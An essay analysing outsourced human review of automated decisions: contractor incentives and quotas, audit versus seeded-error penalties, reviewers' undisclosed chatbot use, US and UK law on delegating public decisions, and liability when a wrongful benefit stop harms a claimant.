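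Quotas in content moderation are tighter still. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be*. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), they routinely received around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left about 19 seconds for each. But the professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) performed well while averaging 18 seconds per post. Experienced ones became slightly faster, with no loss of accuracy, when the screen highlighted the harmful part of a post and explained the problem. A quota is therefore too high only if it leaves less time than a proper check takes, so the deployer should time some proper checks before setting one.

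The Indian moderators often chose the quickest action. On one platform, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four. Gupta, Thomas and Chatterjee (2025), in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*, watched a moderator skip the items that needed four steps. As a result, some posts, such as impersonations, often stayed online until someone else dealt with them. The benefits agency would create the same incentive if approving a stop took one click and overriding it took a written explanation, because a contractor paid a flat fee per file would earn less for its time on every override.

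A contractor paid per case also has a reason to keep quiet about a bad system. If the software flags twice as many claimants as it should, the contractor can bill for twice as many files.

### Scores and instructions that reward agreement

Buyers of outsourced work receive figures on its quality, but there is a problem with what those figures measure. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes an outsourcing firm that used its performance metrics as a selling point and sometimes shared workers' scores with clients.

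Gupta and colleagues report that moderators have to reach at least 95% accuracy. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who approves every file without reading it would meet that target. If the contractor measures accuracy by agreement with the system, that reviewer scores 100%, while a reviewer who makes no mistakes scores 95% and may receive a warning.

Comparing reviewers with one another doesn't necessarily keep review from becoming a formality. If most reviewers follow the machine, a reviewer who agrees with the majority is also following the machine. *The Data-Production Dispositif* describes groups of workers on online platforms who shared guides so that nobody would depart from the majority's answer and be rated less accurate by the algorithm.

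The answer key can have the same fault. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled texts with suggestions from a language model often accepted them, which pulled the supposedly correct labels towards the model's own. People used one label four times without suggestions and 19 times with them. A contractor that built its answer key from such reviews would overrate both the system and the reviewers who agreed with it.

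Some instructions leave no room for disagreement. A supervisor told one moderator to delete every word the software had highlighted in yellow on a profile. Gupta and colleagues watched the moderator delete flagged words without considering the context. A moderator who follows that instruction exactly adds nothing to the software's decisions. A contractor may still like such rules because they make the work fast and uniform and let it blame the client's rule for wrong decisions.

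A reviewer who sees that a rule is bad may have nobody to tell. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes how outsourcing creates "extreme siloing", which separates moderation from the functions it depends on most. An agency employee who noticed that the tax match kept confusing people with the same name could phone the team that runs the software, but a contractor's employee may not know that the team exists.

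### Short contracts and long silences

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former workers at the outsourcing firms Sama and Teleperformance request their own employment records under the GDPR (*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, 2026). Both firms tied bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay to targets that the contracts didn't specify. The workers said they never saw their evaluation scores. Sama renewed one worker's contract for a single week. A sample of five people who had already spoken out in public can't show how common such terms are, but the documents came from the companies themselves.

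A reviewer whose contract may end next week has little reason to learn the system's typical mistakes or to risk irritating a supervisor with slow, disputed overrides. Whole teams can also lose their jobs at once. Heyworth, in *Wellbeing in Crisis*, cites a Guardian report from April 2026 that a Kenyan firm sacked more than 1,000 workers after losing a contract with Meta. When a contractor's team is dismissed, the client usually loses the team's knowledge of where the software fails.

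Confidentiality terms can keep that knowledge from the deployer even while the team is in place. The Sama agreements covered any information related to the company's operations, bound workers for five years after they left, and allowed the company to seek court orders against them. A reviewer under similar terms who knew that colleagues were approving files unread might be afraid to tell the agency, let alone a claimant. Whistleblowing laws might protect the reviewer, but few people on a moderator's wage could afford to risk a court case.

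Subcontracting leaves less money for the review itself because each firm takes a margin. Suppose the agency pays $5 a file, enough for a $4 check and a $1 margin. The contractor keeps $1 and passes the file to a subcontractor, which also keeps $1. That leaves $3 for a check that costs $4, even though the agency paid a fair price. If the agency has the right to inspect only the contractor's records, it may never find out.

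### Reviewers who use AI to do the review

A reviewer with 72 seconds per file may be tempted to paste it into a chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in reviews of decisions about people, and the closest evidence comes from paid online writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers and people in related work. Of the 100 researchers who had commissioned such tasks, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites estimates that about a third of workers use AI for these tasks.

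Reviewers are most tempted to use a chatbot when the contract asks for written reasons, because they don't need one just to click "approve". Deployers ask for reasons because these used to be hard to write without reading the file. A chatbot can now write a specific and plausible paragraph for each of 400 files, so the paragraph is much weaker evidence that a person thought about the case.

Reviewers may use AI even after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, found AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. This was about 1% of all reviews, but the organisers' detection method was easy to evade and may have caught only the most careless cases. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility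 for what it produces.

AI can help reviewers. An assistant that cited the relevant passages helped people check default judgments more accurately, and a good model might catch more wrong stops than a person with 72 seconds. But an agency that wanted a second model's assessment could buy it directly for much less than it pays for a reviewer. If the reviewer secretly uses a model, the agency pays for human judgment it doesn't get, and the claimant's records may end up with a company the agency has never heard of. The model may also repeat the system's mistake, since it is given the same false tax record.

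### What it costs to make care pay

If the agency can't watch the contractor work, it can try to make carelessness expensive. Suppose a proper check costs the contractor $3 more than a quick one and catches every error, while a quick one catches none. The agency audits 2% of files and charges a penalty for each missed error it finds. A quick check saves $3 for certain. It leads to a penalty only if the recommendation was wrong (5%) and the agency audits that file (2%), which happens once in 1,000 files. Care pays only if:

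penalty > $3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.02) = $3,000

Now suppose that the agency instead makes 2% of the queue seeded errors. It knows the right answer to each one, so a careless contractor fails once in 50 files:

penalty > $3 ÷ 0.02 = $150

Over 10,000 files, a careless contractor saves $30,000 and, at these thresholds, can expect to pay $30,000 in penalties under either audits or seeded errors. The audit penalties come from about ten discoveries at $3,000 each, but with luck there might be only four, for a total of $12,000. The seeded-error penalties come from 200 failures at $150 each, and luck can't reduce them for a contractor that checks nothing, because it misses every seeded error.

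The gap between the two penalties widens as the system makes fewer errors. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the audit penalty would have to exceed $15,000, while the penalty for missing a seeded error would stay at $150.

Rewarding accuracy is even more expensive than penalizing errors. To create the same incentive, the agency would have to pay $3,000 for every audited file the contractor got right, an average of $60 per file for $3 worth of care. Nearly all of this money would reward answers the system had already got right. If the agency instead paid $150 for each seeded error caught, it would spend an average of $3 per file, however accurate the system was.

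*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof covers any scheme that bases pay only on whether the final answers are right and never makes the reviewer pay money back, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. As the AI's error rate p falls toward zero, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit. Under simple schemes it grows at least in proportion to 1/p, and more elaborate schemes can at best reduce this to growth in proportion to log(1/p). With seeded errors, the incentive depends on how many errors the buyer adds and how much it pays for each one caught, not on p.

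The figures of $3,000 and $150 rest on several assumptions that often fail:

- **Checks are imperfect.** If a proper check catches 70% of errors and a quick one 20%, the penalties must double to $6,000 and $300. A careful contractor would then pay for honest misses too, and would add that to its price.
- **Auditors miss errors.** If the audit recognises only half of the mistakes in the files it examines, the $3,000 doubles again.
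- **Reviewers recognise the seeded errors.** They can then check those files carefully and skim the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's own past mistakes, which look natural because they are.
- **Overrides are free.** A contractor that pays only for missed errors can protect itself by overriding everything, so the agency has to charge for wrong overrides as well.
- **The reviewer feels the penalty.** The contractor pays it, but an employee does the checking. A contractor might respond by giving staff more time, or just by threatening them.

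The contractor must also be able to pay the penalty, and a court must be willing to enforce it. In Bauer's model, each of these conditions limits how large the penalty can be. English courts won't enforce a penalty clause that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of contract law, which US courts often follow, ties agreed damages more closely to loss. If a wrong stop costs the agency $400 to put right, a $3,000 penalty looks hard to defend. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as a legitimate interest.

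Even $150 could be open to challenge, because missing a seeded error harms nobody. The agency can probably avoid this by lowering the basic fee and paying a bonus for each seeded error caught, so that the money is part of the price.

### Would the agency's own staff do better?

Many of these pressures exist without a contractor. Poland's counsellors had about five minutes per interview, and Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards of the cases they had cleared. ICML's reviewers were academics judging one another's work. The economic pressures apply to employees too. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, found that any organisation must pay more for vigilance as its AI becomes more reliable. It may then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. They recommend AI that is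 predictably weak at particular tasks, so that people know which tasks to check.

Outsiders can also be more willing to criticise, as Deloitte was when it reviewed the penalty system of the department that was paying it. But that was a single review, which the department published. A contractor that reviews files every day and needs the manager of the automated system to renew its contract every year is less free to criticise. It would be freer if someone else chose and paid it.

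None of this research compares employees and contractors on the same queue, so it can't show that contractors catch fewer errors. But there are good reasons to expect contracting to weaken an already weak check. An agency that rushes its own staff eventually pays for the resulting appeals and back payments. A contractor that rushes keeps the savings and pays for the consequences only if the contract requires it. The agency can also watch its own reviewers work, but it needs permission or a contract clause to watch a contractor's.

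### What a contract can fix

Most of the mechanisms have a matching contract term, though several terms only reduce the problem.

| Mechanism | Contract term | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per case and throughput targets | Pay for reviewers' hours and cap the cases per shift, using timed proper checks | Time on a file doesn't prove attention |
| Scores that reward agreement | Score reviewers on seeded errors and on correct cases, never on agreement with the system | Seeded errors may be easier than real ones |
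| Narrow instructions | Let reviewers override for any stated reason, and make the deployer answer reports of faulty rules | The deployer still has to change the software |
| Staff turnover | Set minimum contract lengths and paid training; require notice before a team changes | People still leave a hard, badly paid job |
| Confidentiality | Exempt reports to the deployer and regulators; give the deployer access to review logs | Reviewers may still fear for their jobs |
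| Subcontracting | Require consent, and apply the same time limits and inspection rights to every firm in the chain | Each firm still takes a margin |
| Reviewers' own use of AI | Allow only approved tools, and require disclosure and logs | A reviewer can use a private phone |

A cap of 80 cases per shift works better when combined with a bonus for catching seeded errors, because the cap gives reviewers time to check and the bonus gives them a reason to do so. The bonus alone is little help to a reviewer who has 400 files to clear.

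Changing the contract can't remove the cost of longer checks. Going from 72 seconds to six minutes per case takes five times as many reviewers, so an agency that now pays for one would have to find the money for four more, send fewer cases to review, or make each check quicker. A contractor also can't check a false tax match against payslips the agency doesn't have, however much time its reviewers get. And a contract can't tie a bonus to correct answers when no certain answer exists, as with VioGén's predictions.

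The deployer may also be content with a formality. If the agency only wants to be able to say that a person approved each stop, the cheapest contractor is enough, and one that overrode 500 recommendations would be a nuisance. Both parties could then agree to every term in the table without enforcing any of them. The claimants would want the terms enforced, but they didn't sign the contract and have probably never seen it.

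## Can a public body hand review to a contractor?

A public body usually has less freedom to outsource review than a bank, which can ask almost anyone to review its loan refusals. The public body's power to fine a driver or stop a benefit comes from a law, which normally says who may use that power. If a contractor's employee uses it without that authority, a court can cancel the decision even if it was correct.

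Courts therefore distinguish between preparing a decision and making it. A contractor may generally collect documents, sort cases and recommend a result, but someone with legal authority has to decide. The distinction is hard to apply when the official sees only the cases the contractor passed on, or signs whatever the contractor recommends.

### Two Florida cities and one vendor

A 2010 Florida law lets cities use cameras to catch drivers who run red lights. Only a traffic enforcement officer may issue the citation, but the city's "agent" may review the images first. American Traffic Solutions (ATS), a Phoenix company, ran the cameras for most of the Florida cities that used them, according to Local 10's *Ruling puts brakes on red-light cameras in most Fla. cities* (2014).

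Eric Arem received a red-light camera citation from the city of Hollywood in 2011. ATS had looked at the images first, and an officer saw them only because ATS had found a violation. The officer clicked "accept", and ATS printed and mailed the notice. An appeal court sided with the city in April 2014 but reversed itself that October, as CBS Miami's *Court Sides With Hollywood Motorist In Red-Light Camera Case* reports. The court now held that Hollywood had unlawfully delegated its police power. According to Midpage's case summary, *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), the court considered dismissing the citation the right remedy. ABA Journal's *Two Florida judges dismiss 24,000 red-light camera tickets in one county* describes how judges later threw out thousands more.

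The city of Aventura also used ATS. Luis Torres Jimenez admitted turning right on red there at a junction marked no-turn-on-red, but challenged the camera programme. In *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal upheld his citation and set out how Aventura's programme differed from Hollywood's.

| | Hollywood, as the *Arem* court described it | Aventura |
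|---|---|---|
| Contract | ATS decides whether an image meets the legal requirements, and drops those that don't | ATS drops only images that clearly show no violation; an officer alone decides on a citation |
| Written rules for sorting | The court's opinion discusses none | The city's rules cover details such as which painted line the tyres must cross |
| Doubtful images | ATS uses its own discretion | ATS sends them to the police |
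| The officer | "Merely acquiesces" in ATS's decision | Studies the photographs and video, then decides as at the roadside |

Aventura's cameras produced about 8,000 images a month. ATS held back 3,000 of them, for example because the light was green or the number plate was illegible. It recorded a reason for each, and a police sergeant periodically checked the reasons. Officers reviewed the other 5,000 and approved 65% to 70% as violations, so they rejected at least 1,500 a month. The court took this as evidence that the officers were not rubber-stamping. It allowed the screening because ATS's sorting required almost no judgement, close calls went to the police, and an identified officer carried out a full professional review before deciding.

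Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Aventura's own 2008 contract contained the wording that the *Arem* court objected to, and the city replaced it in July 2010, just after the new law took effect. The *Arem* opinion doesn't mention written rules, but Hollywood may have had some. ATS drafted most of the options from which Aventura chose its rules. A city could therefore copy much of the lawful arrangement by rewriting documents. It would be harder to fake the officers' review, which the Third District considered the most important difference.

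In *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* (2016), another appeal court disagreed with *Arem*. The Florida Supreme Court settled the dispute in the cities' favour in *Jimenez v. State* (2018). It held that a vendor working under a city's written guidelines may review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination". Probable cause here means reasonable grounds to believe the driver broke the law.

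But the court didn't rule on whether Aventura had unlawfully delegated its powers, because Jimenez had dropped that argument. It decided what "review" meant in the camera law, and it rejected a separate argument that Aventura's guidelines broke the state's requirement of uniform traffic laws. Three justices, who agreed with the result, thought the details of the vendor's relationship with the city didn't matter as long as only officers issued citations. The decision therefore leaves some doubt about whether an officer can click "accept" without looking, which would fail the Third District's test but might be allowed under the three justices' reasoning.

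### Screening that lets people off

ATS's sorting mistakes mostly helped drivers. Someone who had run a red light avoided a fine if ATS wrongly discarded the image, and an officer could still reject any image that ATS wrongly forwarded.

The courts relied on this when drivers complained of unequal treatment. In *City of Aventura v. Lee Stein* (2020), the Third District considered the minimum speeds at which vendors forwarded images of cars turning right on red. West Miami had chosen 10 mph, Aventura 15 and Key Biscayne 25, so a turn at 12 mph could lead to a citation in West Miami but would never reach an officer in the other two. The court held that these figures were instructions to a vendor and didn't change the traffic law. It added that drivers who receive citations can't complain that others escaped citation.

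That reasoning wouldn't protect a vendor that issued citations in the clear cases and sent officers only the doubtful ones. Anyone the vendor cited by mistake would then be punished without an officer having seen the case.

Florida's system still includes private screening. Lindsay (2026) reports in *Orange County votes unanimously to keep red light cameras for 10 years* that a county board voted in June 2026 to keep its cameras for ten more years with a new vendor.

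### Work reserved for federal employees

US federal agencies must reserve "inherently governmental" work for their own employees. A 1998 statute, the FAIR Act, defines this as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of the White House's budget office, adopted that definition in a policy letter with examples and tests. According to Washington Technology's *OFPP keeps classic definition of fed-only work* (2011), the definition covers using discretion in applying government authority and making value judgements in government decisions, including decisions about entitlements. Deciding that a claimant should lose a benefit seems to fit that definition.

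The statute normally excludes gathering information and advising officials. The policy letter also lets contractors exercise some discretion, provided the agency has set the range of acceptable decisions and its officials give final approval or regular oversight. But the contractor's work must not be so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision.

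This standard demands more than a signature. Suppose a contractor gives an official a finished letter stopping a claimant's payments, and the official has ninety seconds to approve it. The official makes the final decision, but the contractor has arguably pre-empted it. The agency could argue otherwise, because the standard sets no minimum time or amount of evidence.

Some work is only "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do it, but the Office of Federal Procurement Policy tells agencies to guard against relying on them too much. Preparing a recommendation about a claimant probably falls into this category.

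The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of "Inherently Governmental Function" in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* explains that the main procurement regulation took its definition from a different document, and that many other laws classify particular functions as inherently governmental or not. Congress has long let private contractors decide Medicare claims, for example. For food assistance, which the states run, federal law generally requires state agencies to have staff hired under a merit system decide who is eligible. A claimant also can't sue over a breach of the policy letter, because it creates no enforceable rights.

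### Private bodies under an agency's control

The US Constitution adds a limit called the private nondelegation doctrine, under which private parties may not exercise governmental power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a system in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

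The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) applied the same distinction to a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate that telecoms companies must pay into the fund. It bases the rate on a private non-profit company's estimates of the fund's costs and the industry's revenue. Challengers argued that the company was in effect setting the rate.

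The court disagreed because the company was subordinate to the FCC. The commission appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, and has to ask the commission when a rule is unclear. Anyone harmed by the company's actions can ask the commission to review the matter from scratch. The company's estimates take effect only after the commission has had a chance to revise them and has approved them.

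The challengers replied that the commission approved the estimates almost automatically. The court considered this irrelevant, because it was enough that the estimates needed the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It also noted that revisions might be few because the commission was inattentive, because it settled disagreements informally beforehand, or because the company's task was too narrow to leave much to dispute.

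The court was right that an approval rate is ambiguous, for the same reason that an override rate is. But under its rule, officials could approve recommendations without scrutiny even if nobody doubted that they were doing so. The Third District, by contrast, examined what Aventura's officers did before they clicked. Under the federal doctrine alone, the benefits agency could probably hire a contractor to recommend all 10,000 stops and have an official sign them unread.

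Estimating a fund's costs is also quite different from judging one person's claim, where the Constitution separately requires a fair procedure. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed private insurers to appoint the people who made the final decision on some disputed Medicare claims. It saw no proof of bias, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and gained nothing from refusing them. That reasoning would help a contractor much less if it earned a share of the savings from refusals, as companies do under Medicare's WISeR model.

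The doctrine's future is also uncertain. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson expressed doubts about it in the FCC case.

### "The one who decides must hear"

In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that livestock dealers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The dealers alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if true, because the statute required a full hearing and "the one who decides must hear".

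The court required the person who made the decision to consider the evidence behind it. The Secretary didn't have to sit through every hearing, and assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence. Under the same rule, a contractor could summarise a claimant's file for the benefits agency, but an official could not sign an order stopping benefits without considering the evidence.

A later ruling in the same dispute made that duty very hard to enforce. The dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said this should never have happened. It reasoned that courts don't question judges about how they reached a judgment, and that officials deserve similar respect. Later cases allow exceptions, mainly when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

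There are good reasons for this restriction. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year couldn't function if its officials had to testify about each one, and officials might stop discussing difficult cases frankly with colleagues. But the restriction also protects an official who signs everything unread. A claimant may have a right to a decision-maker who considered the evidence but have no ordinary way to check that the official did.

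Jimenez was in a better position because the officer who issued his citation testified about what she saw in the video and why she considered it a violation. In a federal case, a claimant might try to obtain the software's logs instead. These could show that an official opened a file for three seconds, and no one would have to ask what the official was thinking. It isn't clear how readily courts would order an agency to hand over the logs.

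Courts also don't apply the 1936 rule to every government decision. It came from a statute that required a hearing, and many routine decisions have no such requirement.

### Ministers, officials and contractors in the UK

UK law starts from a similar rule. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that whoever holds a power must make the decision unless the law allows delegation, so a court might treat a computer's decision as unlawful delegation.

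Ministers can't personally make the millions of decisions that statutes assign to them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), where an official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a company's food factory, the Court of Appeal held that an official's decision counts as the minister's own. The minister remains answerable to Parliament for the decision and for choosing a suitable official.

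The Carltona principle covers civil servants because they belong to the minister's department and work under the minister's authority. It doesn't ordinarily cover a contractor's employees, because they work for someone else. If the benefits agency were a government department, its own junior staff could stop a payment in the minister's name, but a contractor's reviewer would normally need separate legal authority.

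Under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, a minister can make an order that lets a contractor exercise a function that an official could otherwise exercise. The authorisation can last up to ten years. The minister can withdraw it at any time, and can exercise the function personally even while it is in force. The Act generally excludes judicial functions, powers to make legislation, powers of entry, search and seizure, and functions that necessarily affect someone's liberty. It has a parallel procedure for councils, and a 2002 order under that procedure allowed them to contract out work on housing benefit.

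The UK can therefore lawfully let a contractor decide a benefit claim. In most respects, the 1994 Act treats the contractor's actions as the public body's own, which also affects liability.

UK social security law has let a computer make benefit decisions since 1998, if an official is responsible for its operation. The benefits agency's software might therefore have legal authority to stop a payment, while the contractor's reviewer, who is supposed to be the safeguard, does not.

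### Knowing enough to decide

An official who has the authority to make a decision can still act unlawfully by making it without enough information. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to reorganise its schools. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. A decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

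This Tameside duty is usually modest. The decision-maker chooses how much to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought the inquiry sufficient. The duty can be heavier when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case that suggests a more demanding duty in some decisions to detain migrants.

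The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to councils that use outside AI platforms. A council that can't explain where a system's key inputs came from, or how relevant and reliable they are, may struggle to defend its decision. This seems right, though officials don't need to understand every line of code. At the benefits agency, they should at least know that the tax match sometimes mixes up people with the same name, and how the contractor's reviewers check for this.

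The Court of Appeal took a similar approach to equality law in *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition in South Wales. The police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias, partly because the vendor kept details of its training data secret. The court understood why the vendor wanted secrecy, but held that this didn't excuse the police from their own duty to investigate. A contractor's confidentiality clause probably wouldn't excuse the benefits agency either.

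The duty might also apply to information that the agency never collected. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can use Tameside and equality law to challenge decisions affected by missing data. An agency would be an obvious target if it had relied on a contractor for three years without ever testing how many errors the contractor's reviewers caught. The challenge might not succeed, because the agency could argue that an override button and trained reviewers were reasonable precautions.

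The options an official has at final sign-off can also cause legal problems. If the law gives an official a choice between several outcomes, the official must remain free to consider them all. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that a public body unlawfully restricts its own discretion if it reduces this choice to a yes or no on an algorithm's recommendation. For example, if the benefits agency can legally stop, reduce or suspend a payment, but its screen offers only "approve stop" and "reject", an official who uses that screen carefully may still be acting unlawfully.

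Judges have not yet worked out how most of these principles apply to AI. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, said in a speech that lawyers had given limited thought so far to how AI in administration might affect judicial review. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, has taken on a project on automated public-sector decisions.

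### Three contracts for the benefits agency

Suppose the law gives the agency's officials the power to stop payments and doesn't mention contractors. The agency could hire a contractor to advise on every case, screen out some cases, or decide them all. In the table, the agency is a federal one in the US and a government department in the UK.

| The contractor's role | United States | United Kingdom | What remains unsettled |
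|---|---|---|---|
| Advises; an official decides every stop | Lawful if the official really decides | Lawful if the official knows enough and considers every option | How little an official can do before the signature becomes worthless |
| Drops clearly wrong stops; an official decides the rest | Probably lawful, with written rules and doubtful cases going to the official | Probably lawful as preparation | How much judgement the contractor may use in sorting |
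| Lets clear stops take effect; an official sees only doubtful ones | Probably unlawful without a statute | Probably unlawful, unless the computer has legal authority to decide | Who has decided the cases that no official saw |
| Decides every case | Needs authority from Congress | Needs an order under the 1994 Act or another statute | How much control the agency must keep |

When the contractor only advises, the agency's main problem is time. An official would need about 833 hours to spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 recommendations, or 28 hours to spend ten seconds on each. The FCC decision suggests that ten-second reviews would survive a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine. They would be more vulnerable under the *Morgan* and Tameside duties, if a claimant could prove how the official had worked.

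Screening could save time, but its legality depends on which cases the official never sees. Suppose the contractor drops 600 recommendations as clearly wrong and an official decides the other 9,400. This resembles Aventura's system, because no one loses money without an official's decision and payments continue if the contractor drops a case by mistake.

Now suppose the contractor lets 8,000 apparently clear stops take effect and sends the official the 2,000 doubtful ones. If 1% of the clear stops are wrong, 80 people lose their payments without an official looking at their files. The contractor has made the final human choice in all 8,000 cases, even if the agency calls this sorting. In the UK, the agency might reply that its computer lawfully made those decisions and the contractor only picked some out for an extra check. The 1998 provision gives that argument some support, but the agency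 would then be admitting that no person decided, which brings in the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

An agency that lets a contractor decide every case needs explicit legal authority, like the powers that Australia delegated to its job-service providers. The agency should also keep the power to reconsider any decision and give the contractor binding instructions, because the Supreme Court relied on similar controls in the FCC case. Once the agency has that authority, a claimant has to show that the contractor decided unfairly or wrongly, not just that a contractor made the decision.

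Without it, the agency may lose in court even if most of its decisions were correct. Jimenez admitted that he had made the illegal turn, but the county court still dismissed his citation, which the appeal court later restored. If a court found the benefits agency's contract unlawful, it could cancel all 10,000 stops, including the 9,500 correct ones, and leave officials to decide those cases again.

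## Who answers when contracted review fails?

When a tribunal rules that an agency wrongly stopped someone's benefits, the agency normally has to pay the missing money, but the claimant may get nothing for losses she suffered while she waited. Suppose an agency stops paying Rosa because it matched her to the tax records of someone with the same name. Three months later she wins her appeal and receives $2,400 in back payments. By then she has lost her flat and spent $1,500 on late fees and moving.

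### One wrongful stop, four parties

The vendor had warned in its manual that the tax match sometimes mixes up people with the same name, but its screen hid the date of birth. The agency had set a quota of ninety seconds a file. The contractor's logs showed that some reviewers spent far less, and the one who had Rosa's file approved the stop after four seconds.

| | What it controlled | What it knew | What it owes Rosa | Its likely defence |
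|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The click on her file | The recommendation and whatever the screen showed | Usually nothing she can enforce in practice, since an employer normally answers for an employee's negligence | The quota and the screen ruled out a proper check |
| Contractor | Training, supervision and the real pace of work | How long each reviewer spent on each file | Data protection duties, where such laws apply; a wider duty of care is uncertain | It followed the agency's instructions |
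| Vendor | The matching rule and the screen | That the rule confuses namesakes | Little, unless a product or discrimination law applies | It warned the agency |
| Agency | The choice of system, the quota, the contract and the decision | The manual, and whatever it asked the contractor to report | A lawful decision, an appeal and the missing payments | The appeal has put things right |

The agency is the easiest party to hold responsible, because the decision is its own. Outsourcing doesn't usually change that. Under the UK's 1994 contracting-out Act, for example, a contractor's acts count as the minister's, except in criminal proceedings and in disputes over the contract between the two.

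But the agency may owe Rosa no more than her back payments. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let people sue officials for damages over disability benefits they had wrongly lost, because Congress had already provided an appeals system. The English Court of Appeal similarly held in *Jones v Department of Employment* that an official deciding a claim for unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care.

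Suing the vendor is also difficult. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not a lost benefit payment on its own.

### The moral crumple zone

If the law doesn't settle who is responsible, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the mistake, even if they had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses well-known accidents to show how this happens.

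One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

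Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news outlets focused on the pilots.

Elish accepts that the operators in both cases made mistakes. She objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation when other people had designed the controls, skipped the maintenance or approved the training.

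Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the public blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story came out. Elish expects crumple zones, where operators take the blame for a system's failure, to form mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident.

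Stopping one person's benefits gets no publicity, and Rosa doesn't know who reviewed her file. But if a newspaper later reported a hundred evictions, the agency could announce that it had dismissed the contractor, and the contractor that it had dismissed the reviewers. Contracting therefore gives the agency a whole firm to blame. Elish's article is about public perceptions of fault rather than legal liability, and reviewers can lose their jobs this way even if nobody sues.

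### When the reviewer really was careless

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if needed. Chiodo and colleagues write that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in safety features while its own software was driving.

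Nobody could have reacted to that warning in time. But the driver's job was to watch the road, and she was looking down, allegedly at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Uber could have checked video of its drivers but rarely did. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors brought no charges against Uber. The company did settle with the victim's family within weeks, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold it accountable in any form.

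The driver was careless and also took blame that belonged partly to her employer. Elish's concept fits both facts, as long as nobody uses it to excuse every operator. Suppose the agency had allowed six minutes a file, the screen had shown both dates of birth, and Rosa's reviewer had approved 400 files in half an hour while watching football. That reviewer would have had real control and would deserve the blame. The contractor would still have to explain why nobody noticed how fast the files were being approved.

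The formal account fits this case less well. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a single human choice at the end makes responsibility clear, while a long exchange with the system explains more but makes responsibility less clear.

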